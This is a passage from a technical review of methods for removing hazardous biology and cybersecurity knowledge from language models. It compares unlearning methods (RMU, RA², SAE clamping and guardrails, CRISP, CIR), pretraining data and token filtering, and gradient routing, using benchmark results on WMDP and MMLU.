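- They put a complete WMDP question, with its answer, before an MMLU question.
- They put a one-line label before the question, which read either "general biology" or "biosecurity risk".

After RMU, Zephyr-7B still scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU questions, close to the original model's 58.1%. With a WMDP question in front, it scored 29.4%, not much better than guessing. The original model still scored 55.9%, so the extra text had little effect on it. The other changes did less harm. With the replaced option, the RMU model scored 51.5%, compared with 61.1% for the original, and with the biosecurity label it scored 50.0%, compared with 53.1%.

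Ling and colleagues asked a model treated with RMU what pigment gives plants their green colour, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. They then added a note saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity risk review and that nobody was asking for operational instructions. That was enough to make the same model reply "This is a saaaa". When the same note preceded a question about which blood cells carry oxygen, the model began a sentence about a group of people involved in accidents in 2019.

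These failures would be a serious nuisance to a vaccine researcher, but they are poor evidence that the model stores hazardous and harmless knowledge together. The MMLU questions can be on any subject. One example places a WMDP question before an abstract algebra problem, and another test question is about valuing a company's inventory, neither of which requires virology. A more likely explanation is that the hazardous text disrupts the model's activations and the disruption carries over to the words that follow. If so, the test measures how far the disruption spreads through a prompt, which depends on how the method works.

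BLUR has a similar design. For its WMDP part, Hu and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry as open-ended questions and joined each to a harmless question, drawn at random from 713 in seven college subjects. They compared the unlearned model's answer with the original model's answer to the harmless question alone. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, divided by the length of the original model's answer. For all five unlearning methods they tested this way, the score fell by more than two-thirds when the harmless question was joined to a hazardous one. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget texts worse, it fell from 0.234 to 0.056.

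This apparent collateral damage is hard to judge without a baseline, because a model that answers two questions at once will naturally say less about each. Ling and colleagues later ran the original model on the combined questions, and it scored only 0.238. Gradient ascent preserved 24% of that score, compared with 23% of the original model's score on the harmless questions alone. RMU, which Ling and colleagues added to the comparison, preserved 54% and 56%. Relative to the original model, only two of the eight methods did clearly worse on the combined questions than on the harmless ones. Most of the damage that BLUR found was therefore already present when the model was given only harmless questions.

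Hu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in the forget texts. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the reported scores for the other methods moved by less than two points, and some rose. If shared structure alone caused the damage, it should have appeared with every method. But the other methods may have removed less of the dangerous knowledge. When Ling and colleagues ran gradient ascent hard enough to bring Zephyr-7B close to guessing on WMDP, its score on all of MMLU fell to 27.0%.

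### How much of the damage comes from the method

Ling and colleagues blame RMU's target. RMU moves the model's activations for hazardous text towards a random, distant point that no ordinary text produces, and activations for harmless questions near the forgotten domain move in the same direction. Their method, RA² (Retain-Anchored Attraction), instead moves the activations for hazardous text towards ones that the model already uses for something else.

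It begins by collecting activations from Wikipedia text and choosing 5,000 of them, spread as widely as possible, as anchors. For each token of hazardous text, it finds the nearest few anchors (three for Zephyr-7B) and pulls the token's activations towards them. The forget loss for activations *u* is:

*L*_forget = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (1 − cos(*u*, *r*ⱼ))

The *r*ⱼ are the nearest anchors, and the weights *a*ⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for closer anchors. The cosine is 1 when *u* points the same way as an anchor, so the loss falls as their directions align. As in RMU, a retain loss keeps the activations of ordinary text nearly unchanged, though here it applies one layer later. Later layers then receive activations close to ones they can process, even when the text is hazardous.

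With RA², Zephyr-7B scored 56.6% on ordinary MMLU questions and 43.0% when a WMDP question came first. With RMU, it scored 56.4% and 29.4%. The gap in the second score persisted over ten training runs, which averaged 42.2% for RA² and 29.5% for RMU. The RA² model also answered the chlorophyll question correctly after the biosecurity note. It had unlearned slightly less than the RMU model, scoring 29.8% on WMDP biology and 29.2% on cybersecurity, compared with 28.6% and 26.6%. This difference might account for a little of its advantage.

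Another experiment largely removes that doubt. Ling and colleagues reversed the sign of the forget loss, so that training pushed hazardous text away from the anchors, and left everything else alone. The two versions forgot almost equally well and had nearly the same overall MMLU scores:

| Zephyr-7B, score (%) | Towards anchors | Away from anchors |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 27.3 | 26.3 |
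| MMLU | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| MMLU after a WMDP question | 43.0 | 24.0 |

The model, the texts and the amount forgotten were practically the same, but the direction of the push made a difference of 19 points. Any structure that the hazardous and harmless knowledge shared in Zephyr-7B before unlearning was the same both times.

The remaining loss also varies with the method. From the original model's 55.9%, RMU lost about 26 points when a WMDP question came first, and RA² lost about 13. When Ling and colleagues combined their anchors with NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, the model scored 49.1%, a loss of about 7 points, with WMDP still at 29.8%. The model was the same each time, so none of these figures can be read as the amount of overlap. CRISP also lost less than RMU in ordinary biology, which supports the same conclusion.

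Someone who thinks the two can't be separated can still point to the legitimate abilities that RA² failed to preserve. On Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, the score on harmless questions after a WMDP question fell from 73.0% to 50.6%, and even the ordinary MMLU score fell by more than six points. Increasing the strength of RA² by a third on Zephyr-7B lowered the average WMDP score only from 30.6% to 28.1%, but it lowered the score on harmless questions after a WMDP question from 44.6% to 32.6%. The researchers tested no model larger than about eight billion parameters. Their scores also average over all the subjects in MMLU, so the results don't show whether RA² preserves performance in virology or computer security, where the case for overlap is strongest.

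Better methods also don't answer the argument from harmless parts, and they may even strengthen it, because a model that keeps more of its virology has more material from which it might reconstruct what was removed. A low WMDP score doesn't rule that out, because the benchmark's multiple-choice questions test separate pieces of knowledge, and the usual scoring takes the model's first choice of letter without letting it reason.

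## The view that hazardous knowledge has features of its own

RMU shifts the activations of whole texts, so it is likely to disturb any harmless virology in them too. A more hopeful view is that hazardous knowledge has its own features, which a developer could find and suppress without changing the rest of the model. Most attempts at this use sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

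An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the model's activations *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *a*, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activations, *ĥ*:

*a* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec

The *W*s and *b*s are the SAE's own parameters. The function σ sets most entries to zero, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature.

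To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of general text through the language model, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the SAE's parameters to make this loss small:

*L* = ‖*ĥ* − *h*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes the SAE to use few of them. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

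Suppose some common kind of text produces activations at the point (3, 4). Two features along the axes can reproduce this point with strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7*λ*. A single feature of length 1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reproduce it with a strength of 5, at a penalty of 5*λ*. An SAE therefore tends to learn a feature for any combination that occurs often, without anyone specifying which subjects to look for.

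The features in the resulting list, called a dictionary, have no names. To find the features relevant to a topic, researchers run forget and retain texts through the model and the SAE, then compare how often and how strongly each feature is active on the two sets of texts.

### Early results with single features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, made an early attempt to unlearn hazardous biology this way, using two of Google's small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the WMDP questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the older model, gemma-2b-it, that left 172 of 1,273. (For 39 of these, it still chose the right answer in every order when the researchers left out the question itself.)

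They examined one feature from the middle of that model that was active on text about evolution, natural selection and mutation. Setting it to zero on a related question had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. When they clamped the feature, forcing it to about −20 whenever it was active, more than 99% of the probability moved to a wrong answer. The model did no worse on unrelated MMLU questions, even with the feature clamped to −30.

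So a single feature can change an answer with few side effects in other subjects. But this is weak evidence that dangerous knowledge has its own features, because natural selection is ordinary biology. The researchers checked for side effects only on general web text and in history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they would not have noticed if the model had become worse at explaining evolution.

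Setting the feature to zero had no effect, though it should have changed the answer if the model had relied on this feature alone. A large negative value not only removes the feature but also adds a long vector in the opposite direction, which later layers may be unable to handle. Farrell and colleagues checked this by using their selected features to trigger the intervention but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features. In the newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge. In gemma-2b-it it worked about as well as before, so in that model the selected features may have served only to recognise biology text.

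One feature affects only some of the questions, so the researchers also clamped several at once in gemma-2-2b-it. They discarded every feature active on more than 1% of the tokens in Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous papers, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50. This lowered the WMDP score about as far as RMU did. It reduced accuracy in unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but raised the loss on general web text less. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the methods for using them would have to improve to match RMU.

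### Steering only when the subject comes up

Clamping is a form of steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights. Later researchers tried to reduce the side effects by steering only when a prompt seems to be about the forbidden subject.

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) chose features by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology, which resembles it more closely than Wikipedia does. They tested two versions of clamping on Gemma-2-2B. One clamps five of the selected features to −300 when their activity passes a small threshold. The other uses ten of the selected features only as a trigger for clamping a different feature, which an automatic label linked to refusals.

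| Gemma-2-2B, score (%) | WMDP biology | Retained MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamping the selected features | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Clamping the refusal feature | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Both versions removed slightly more hazardous knowledge than RMU, but they lowered the general-knowledge score by two to four points, while RMU did not lower it. That score is an average over history, geography, human ageing and computer science. A footnote adds college biology, but averaging over so many subjects would hide most of any loss in biology.

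A stricter trigger reduces this cost. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced dynamic SAE guardrails, which judge a whole prompt before changing anything:

1. The developer scores each feature by its average squared activation on hazardous papers and on Wikipedia text, and selects a few features that are strong on the papers and have a high ratio between the two scores.
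2. For each text, the developer computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active.
3. The developer sets a threshold that 95% of the Wikipedia texts stay below.
4. If a user's prompt exceeds the threshold, the system clamps all the selected features at every token. Otherwise it leaves the model alone.

They tested gemma-2-2b-it on the 522 WMDP biology questions that it answered correctly in every order of the answer choices, so the original model scores 100%. The guardrails lowered this to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the method of Farrell and colleagues. With all three methods, accuracy stayed at or above 99% on 305 similarly chosen MMLU questions. With the guardrails, the model missed only about two of these, in human ageing.

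The MMLU questions came from the same four subjects that Farrell and colleagues had used, which didn't include general biology, so they couldn't show whether the removal was clean. In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose their 20 features just by searching the automatic labels for the concept "Biology", and still got a better trade-off than RMU. A system that blocked all of biology would do well on this test, so a good score can't show that the features separate dangerous virology from harmless virology.

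Their experiment with fiction is a better test of whether closely related knowledge can be separated. They trained the same Gemma model on the Harry Potter novels, then tried to make it forget them while keeping what it knew from a fan-written encyclopaedia about the series. Its score on questions about the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on questions about the encyclopaedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU, when tuned to preserve the encyclopaedia material, barely lowered the score on the novels. Features can therefore help separate two bodies of text on the same subject, though novels and encyclopaedias also differ in style.

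In the extreme case, the features are used only to detect the subject. Li and colleagues, whose cybersecurity detector sometimes gave false alarms at confident phrasing, had their system answer "I don't know" whenever the detector fired. Two models with between one and two billion parameters then scored 0% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. That is far below chance, so it reflects withheld answers rather than missing knowledge. MMLU scores fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The researchers prove that the average damage to harmless prompts can't exceed the rate of false alarms multiplied by the worst damage one false alarm can do. The important measure for such a system is how often harmless security questions trigger the detector, and MMLU contains few of those questions.

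Steering of this kind doesn't even need an SAE. GUARD-IT, which Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, groups the forget texts by topic and averages the model's activations for each group. When a prompt resembles one or more groups, the system takes their average *p* and subtracts whatever part of it points along the average for retained texts, *r*:

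*v* = *p* − (*p*·*r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*

GUARD-IT then turns the model's activations away from *v* without changing their length. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU by less than a point, slightly better than RMU on both measures. The trigger matters a great deal, since applying a single direction to every prompt in a test with invented authors reduced the smallest model's score for general usefulness to zero. But the trigger comes from a separate network that compares the prompt with the forget texts and doesn't use the model's activations. The trigger's success therefore shows that the texts are distinguishable, but gives little evidence about how the model stores their content.

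All these systems leave the hazardous knowledge in the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the steering.

### CRISP

CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, uses SAE features to decide what to remove and then trains the change into the model's weights. It selects features in two steps. The first counts the tokens on which each feature *f* is active in the hazardous texts and in the retained texts, and takes the difference:

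Δφ(*f*) = φ(*f*, hazardous) − φ(*f*, retained)

CRISP keeps the *k* features with the largest differences. The second step adds up each feature's strength over all tokens, *A*, and takes a ratio:

ρ(*f*) = *A*(*f*, hazardous) / (*A*(*f*, retained) + *ε*)

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. CRISP discards features whose ratio is below a threshold τ. An invented example shows why it needs both steps. Suppose that every feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is active:

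| Feature | Active tokens, hazardous | Active tokens, retained | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section headings | 9,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Viral infection | 800 | 20 | 780 | 40 |
| A rare surname | 5 | 0 | 5 | very large |

Keeping the two largest differences removes the surname, which has a very high ratio only because it is rare. Applying a threshold of 3 to the ratio then removes the headings, which are common everywhere, and leaves only viral infection.

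The developer then trains a small set of added weights with three losses. The first lowers the strength of the selected features on hazardous texts. The second keeps the model's activations on retained texts close to those of a frozen copy, as in RMU. The third does the same for 20 harmless passages about the subject, such as an explanation of how vaccines work, so the model can still write sensibly about the subject.

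For biology, the researchers used 5,000 abstracts on expert-level virology and 5,000 on general biology. They compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model to treat a hazardous topic as it would a harmless one. They tried 200 settings for each method, chose the best setting using half of the questions, and reported scores on the other half. They also had each model's writing rated from 0 to 2 for fluency and for whether it stayed on topic.

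| Model and method | WMDP biology (%) | Retained biology (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 | 1.20 |
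| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 | 1.63 |

The best results for the view that hazardous knowledge has features of its own come from Gemma-2-2B. The model lost nearly all its measurable advantage over guessing on WMDP biology, but less than one point on ordinary biology. A developer can therefore disable most of this model's hazardous biology knowledge without disabling much of its ordinary biology knowledge, whatever structure the two share.

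But the retained biology covers only the high-school and college sections of MMLU. The researchers did not report a separate score for virology, the subject in which RMU does the most damage. The fluency score is the closest to a test of virology, because its 100 writing prompts cover related concepts like infection as well as general ones like genetics. CRISP lowered that score by more than a third on Llama-3.1-8B, so it did affect how the model writes about biology, even where the model can still pick the right answer to a college question.

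### What the selected features stand for

Ashuach and colleagues list the ten most salient target, benign and shared features in one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with automatic labels. The target features, which CRISP suppresses, all have labels about infection or immunity, such as viral infections in mammals, yellow fever, the spread of infectious disease, and the workings of immune cells. The labels for the benign features include clinical research, catalysts for making materials, the brain, and economic events in Russia. The shared features, which are frequent in both sets of abstracts, have labels about topics such as programming, music and ownership.

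The researchers describe the target features as capturing harmful biosecurity concepts, but the features could equally describe what an infectious-disease doctor knows. One target feature in Gemma-2-2B, for example, is labeled "Terms related to vaccines and immunization". The features clearly separate virology from the rest of biology, but their labels don't show which virology is dangerous. This is because the researchers compared expert virology texts with general biology texts, so any feature of ordinary virology would count as a target. To find features specific to danger, they would have had to compare hazardous virology papers with harmless ones.

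The Gemma labels are also much less consistent. Five of the ten target features have labels about disease or health, while the other five have labels about flowers, financial crises, economic inequality, ongoing commitments, and codes or identifiers. The flower and financial crisis features are the pair that also responded to texts about viral replication, poisoning and terrorism, and "crisis" might describe the financial one better than its label does. If a feature combines several meanings, suppressing it on hazardous texts could weaken all of them, though CRISP's retain loss should limit the effect on other texts. Gemma's shared features aren't all about formatting either, since two of the ten have labels about cancer.

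### How much depends on the dictionary

SAE features depend on both the model and the SAE. Training a second SAE on the same layer with a different number of features will produce a different list.

One reason is feature splitting. Where a small dictionary has one feature for viral disease, a larger one may have separate features for influenza, shingles and yellow fever. Another is absorption, in which a narrow feature also comes to represent part of what a general one represents. A feature for viruses may stop being active on texts about yellow fever, because a single feature that combines both meanings incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Suppressing the virus feature would then leave knowledge of yellow fever in place, and suppressing the yellow-fever feature would also remove some of what the model represents about viruses in general. So a feature that is active only on hazardous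 texts may still contain harmless knowledge.

Dictionary size, the number of features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), can greatly change the measured overlap. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features on four small models that had learned facts about invented authors. They measured overlap as the number of features active on both the author to forget and the authors to retain, divided by the number active on either. They also suppressed the features most specific to each author and measured selectivity, the rise in the model's loss on that author divided by the rise on the others.

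| Model | Overlap, 4,000 features | Overlap, 64,000 features | Selectivity, 4,000 features | Selectivity, 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.960 | 0.964 | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.902 | 0.805 | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.902 | 0.801 | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.944 | 0.331 | 3.08 | 6.06 |

The small Llama model's overlap was 94% with the smallest dictionary and 33% with the largest, although the model and the texts were the same. The overlap also depends on which features are counted. When only the 2,048 features most specific to the author were counted, it fell much less, from 0.909 to 0.739. None of these figures can be the amount of structure that the two bodies of knowledge share inside the model.

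The objection is much weaker against results like CRISP's. If suppressing some set of features lowers one score and leaves another unchanged, the model has directions that separate the two abilities, however the developer found them. A poor dictionary can miss such directions, as the smallest one apparently did in GPT-2 Large, where selectivity rose fivefold with a larger dictionary. But it can't make a failed separation look successful on a fair test. Failures, including the early one with many features, are hard to interpret because a better dictionary might have succeeded. Researchers also use this separation task to grade SAEs. *AbsTopK* (2025) scores them by how far clamping their features lowers WMDP biology scores while MMLU stays almost unchanged.

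Larger dictionaries don't always help, and in GPT-2 Small selectivity fell slightly as the dictionary grew. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary helps only if the model already contains separable structure. If so, repeated failure to find that structure with many dictionaries would be more informative than a single failure. Their largest model has only about a billion parameters, though, and it learned about the invented authors in a short extra round of training, so it may store those facts quite differently from the virology it encountered throughout its training.

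### Removing the common part of an update

Sondej and Yang developed the CIR method after comparing updates for the capitals of France and Spain. It looks for directions specific to hazardous facts by removing whatever is general from an update, and it does not use a dictionary.

The method treats a direction as general if it is common across many texts. For each part of the model it trains, it collects the incoming activations, computes their mean, and finds their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. It then subtracts from each activation *a* whatever lies along the mean and the first *n* components:

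*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*m*) *m*

*a*_pure = *a*′ − Σᵢ (*a*′·*p*ᵢ) *p*ᵢ

Here *m* is the mean scaled to length 1 and the *p*ᵢ are the components. CIR cleans the gradients the same way, then multiplies the two cleaned lists to get the update. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

Suppose the activations for two facts are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, so an update aimed at the first would affect the second almost as much. If the first coordinate is the common direction, removing it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These are at right angles, so an update computed from one no longer affects the other.

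CIR could in principle spare general virology. Sondej and Yang got the best results when they computed the common directions from the hazardous sentences themselves. Those sentences presumably share much ordinary biology, so CIR should leave the directions for it alone and change only what distinguishes one fact from the next. CRISP does nearly the opposite, selecting features that are frequent throughout the hazardous texts.

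The researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They had left out duplicates, questions that test skills, questions with long answers, and questions the model couldn't answer better than chance. For each question, a language model wrote short sentences stating the fact, and three of these served as the forget text. They developed the method on a fifth of the questions and reported results on the rest, 112 in biology and 165 in cybersecurity.

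They stopped CIR as soon as the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Two other methods, held to the same limit, lowered the WMDP score by at most one point, so the researchers allowed them a rise of 3%. In a test of durability, the lasting fall in accuracy was still about 80 times as large with CIR as with the better of the two in biology, and 30 times as large in cybersecurity. (Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the other method's lasting effect in biology must have been little more than a point at most.)

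A rise of 0.1% is very small, but little Wikipedia text concerns virology, so the average could hide a large drop in virology knowledge, as the MMLU average did for Zephyr-7B. Sondej and Yang also trained the model to keep its activations on general biology text, which may have protected some of that knowledge, but they report no scores on harmless biology questions. CIR's results show that a developer can remove selected facts with almost no general damage, but not whether closely related facts survive.

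The facts were also few and unusually easy to isolate, since each had a short answer and appeared in sentences that contained little else. Sondej and Yang expect that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. They note that the existing forget texts are mostly harmless material, and that better ones would take much expert work and be dangerous to publish. Unlearning more facts also makes it more likely that the updates will damage something useful, and a test on 112 questions can't show how quickly that damage would add up.

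## The view that training decides how much is shared

RMU, CRISP and CIR are all applied to a finished model, after ordinary training has determined where hazardous and harmless knowledge are stored. A developer can also intervene earlier, by choosing which texts the model learns from or which of its parameters each text can update. On this view, overlap depends partly on training, so a developer can reduce it before the model is finished. Training reduced the overlap between two languages in the small model that kept Spanish in its own parameters, but subjects that share vocabulary and facts are harder to separate.

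### Leaving documents out

A model trained on no documents about a subject has no knowledge of it to entangle with anything else. Filtering those documents out of the training data therefore avoids the damage that comes from changing shared weights, but the model also misses whatever they would have taught it about neighbouring subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered 550 billion tokens of training text. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored about half of them.

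| Score (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The first row covers only the 868 questions that are hard to guess from the options. For the second, the researchers left the options out of the prompt and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Both filters brought the second score close to the 25% expected from guessing and barely changed general scores.

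The effect on ordinary biology is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues claim no apparent loss only for subjects outside biology, and their keyword list includes terms that vaccine researchers use every day, such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". On a test set of research papers, rewritten papers and web pages, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. (Shilov and colleagues mistakenly attribute these figures to a classifier.) Precision was much lower on the web alone, where a language model checked about 75,000 flagged documents and classified only 11% as containing the target knowledge. At that rate, the strong filter removed about eight other documents for each target document. Much of the harm to adjacent expertise would then come from a crude filter, and a better one could avoid it.

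The filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked certain facts, but they had learned from other text how to read a virology abstract. This fits the argument that a model can rebuild dangerous knowledge from harmless parts, since filtering leaves general abilities in place.

Filtering works most cleanly when the labels are reliable. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read protein sequences instead of text. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could remove viral proteins and their close relatives without judging what a document is about. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing them raised the loss on viral sequences by roughly 0.4 and changed the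 loss on other sequences by no more than 0.008.

Even there, the effect was uneven. In the largest model, retroviruses alone accounted for about three-quarters of the damage to viral sequence prediction. The unfiltered models predicted that family best, so performance on it had the furthest to fall. A little further training on the removed families restored the lost performance, so a clean separation in the training data did not make the loss permanent.

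Hazardous virology has no such label and is a small part of a larger subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

### Leaving out single words

Many documents mix subjects. A web page about indoor farming might mention salmonella once, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole page. In their experiment with medicine and biology, Rathi and Radford avoided this by filtering individual tokens, in three steps:

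1. They ran a sample of documents through an existing model and its sparse autoencoder, and labelled tokens as medical if they strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features. They extended the labels to adjacent tokens so as to catch whole phrases.
2. They trained a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.
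3. They used the classifier on the full training text. In one version, the new model reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. In the other, it sees a placeholder instead.

The models had up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little in biology and nothing measurable in other sciences or the humanities. The document-filtered model did about as well as they did in biology but had more medical knowledge.

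Token filtering keeps the harmless sentences around a medical passage, which a document filter discards. Some overlap persists, because the small loss in biology remains. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, which isn't necessarily the text that most improves a model's medical ability. They consider filtering hard to get right for dual-use information, where the main concern is what the model does for its users.

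They also trained probes to tell medical tokens from others using each model's activations. The filtered models were only slightly worse at this than ordinary ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, which takes some knowledge of medicine. These results bear on how researchers measure overlap, because they show that a model can represent two subjects differently while knowing very little about one of them.

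### Reserving parameters for a subject

Filtering controls what a model reads. Gradient routing instead lets it read everything and controls where it stores what it learns. The version that Shilov and colleagues developed, and used to separate Spanish from English, is called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the subject to be removed.
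2. The developer sorts the training text into three groups: text that is clearly on the subject, text that is clearly on something else, and unlabelled text.
3. During training, each group may use and change only certain parameters, as the table shows.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

| Training text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
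| On the subject | All | Reserved only |
| On something else | All but the reserved | All but the reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first row keeps the subject out of the general parameters. The second trains those parameters to work on their own, so that the model still functions when the developer removes the reserved part.

Shilov and colleagues tried this on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model. An existing Wikipedia classifier assigned each article a single topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, and the researchers treated 90% of the rest as unlabelled.

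The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment, because those often contain some biology. To make the losses easier to compare, they converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 95% less computing power.

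| Compute penalty (%) | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Shilov and colleagues also report a 6% penalty on general knowledge for SGTM. The filters have negative penalties there because the filtered models trained for just as long, and so spent more of their training on general articles.

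The 7% is perhaps the most informative number in the table. The weak filter removed no articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment, so the model got worse at those subjects only because it wasn't trained on the biology articles. Some of a model's ability in medicine comes from biology, and no choice of parameters can preserve that ability once the biology is removed from the training data. The researchers expect a perfect filter to cause a larger loss, since the weak one left in the biology contained in other articles.

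SGTM removed more biology than either filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict one. For the same level of knowledge in those subjects, it also left the model with less knowledge of biology than the filters did. The biology that remained was equivalent to 1% of ordinary training, compared with 5% for the weak filter, but the penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment was 38%, compared with 7%. A developer who mainly wanted to protect medical knowledge would therefore choose the weak filter.

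### How unlabelled text ends up in the right place

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. Gradient routing is less sensitive to such misses because of what researchers call the absorption effect. Once labelled examples have trained the reserved parameters on a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change those parameters most, even though nothing prevents it from changing the rest.

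Shilov and colleagues checked this in their Spanish and English model. They turned off all the restrictions and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each group of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. They found that Spanish text would mainly change the Spanish parameters, while English text would mainly change the general ones.

Some Spanish leaked into the general parameters when part of the Spanish data was unlabelled. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

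But absorption depends on the model treating unlabelled text like the labelled examples. A harmless virology paper may resemble a hazardous one closely enough for the reserved parameters to absorb it too, and the developer would then delete what the model learned from both. A similar effect might explain part of SGTM's 38% penalty on Wikipedia, where most of the medical articles were unlabelled.

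### Modules that can be switched off

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a few small modules to each layer, one per subject. The output of this part of the layer is a sum:

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*_in)

*E*₁ is the core, which is always on. The other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

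When a batch of training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both process it. The module always learns from it, but the core learns from only some of these dual-use batches, about half in the main experiment. When the text is general, the core always learns, and occasionally a randomly chosen module is switched on and learns too, which trains the core to work with or without modules. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a plain-language account of the research, simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen during dual-use text.

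A single training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model, which a developer could offer to different users. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

Roland and colleagues score each version by its compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the text and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. If *L*(*s*) is that loss after *s* steps, *ℓ* is the final loss of the model they are testing, and *ℓ*₀ is the final loss of the ordinary model, then:

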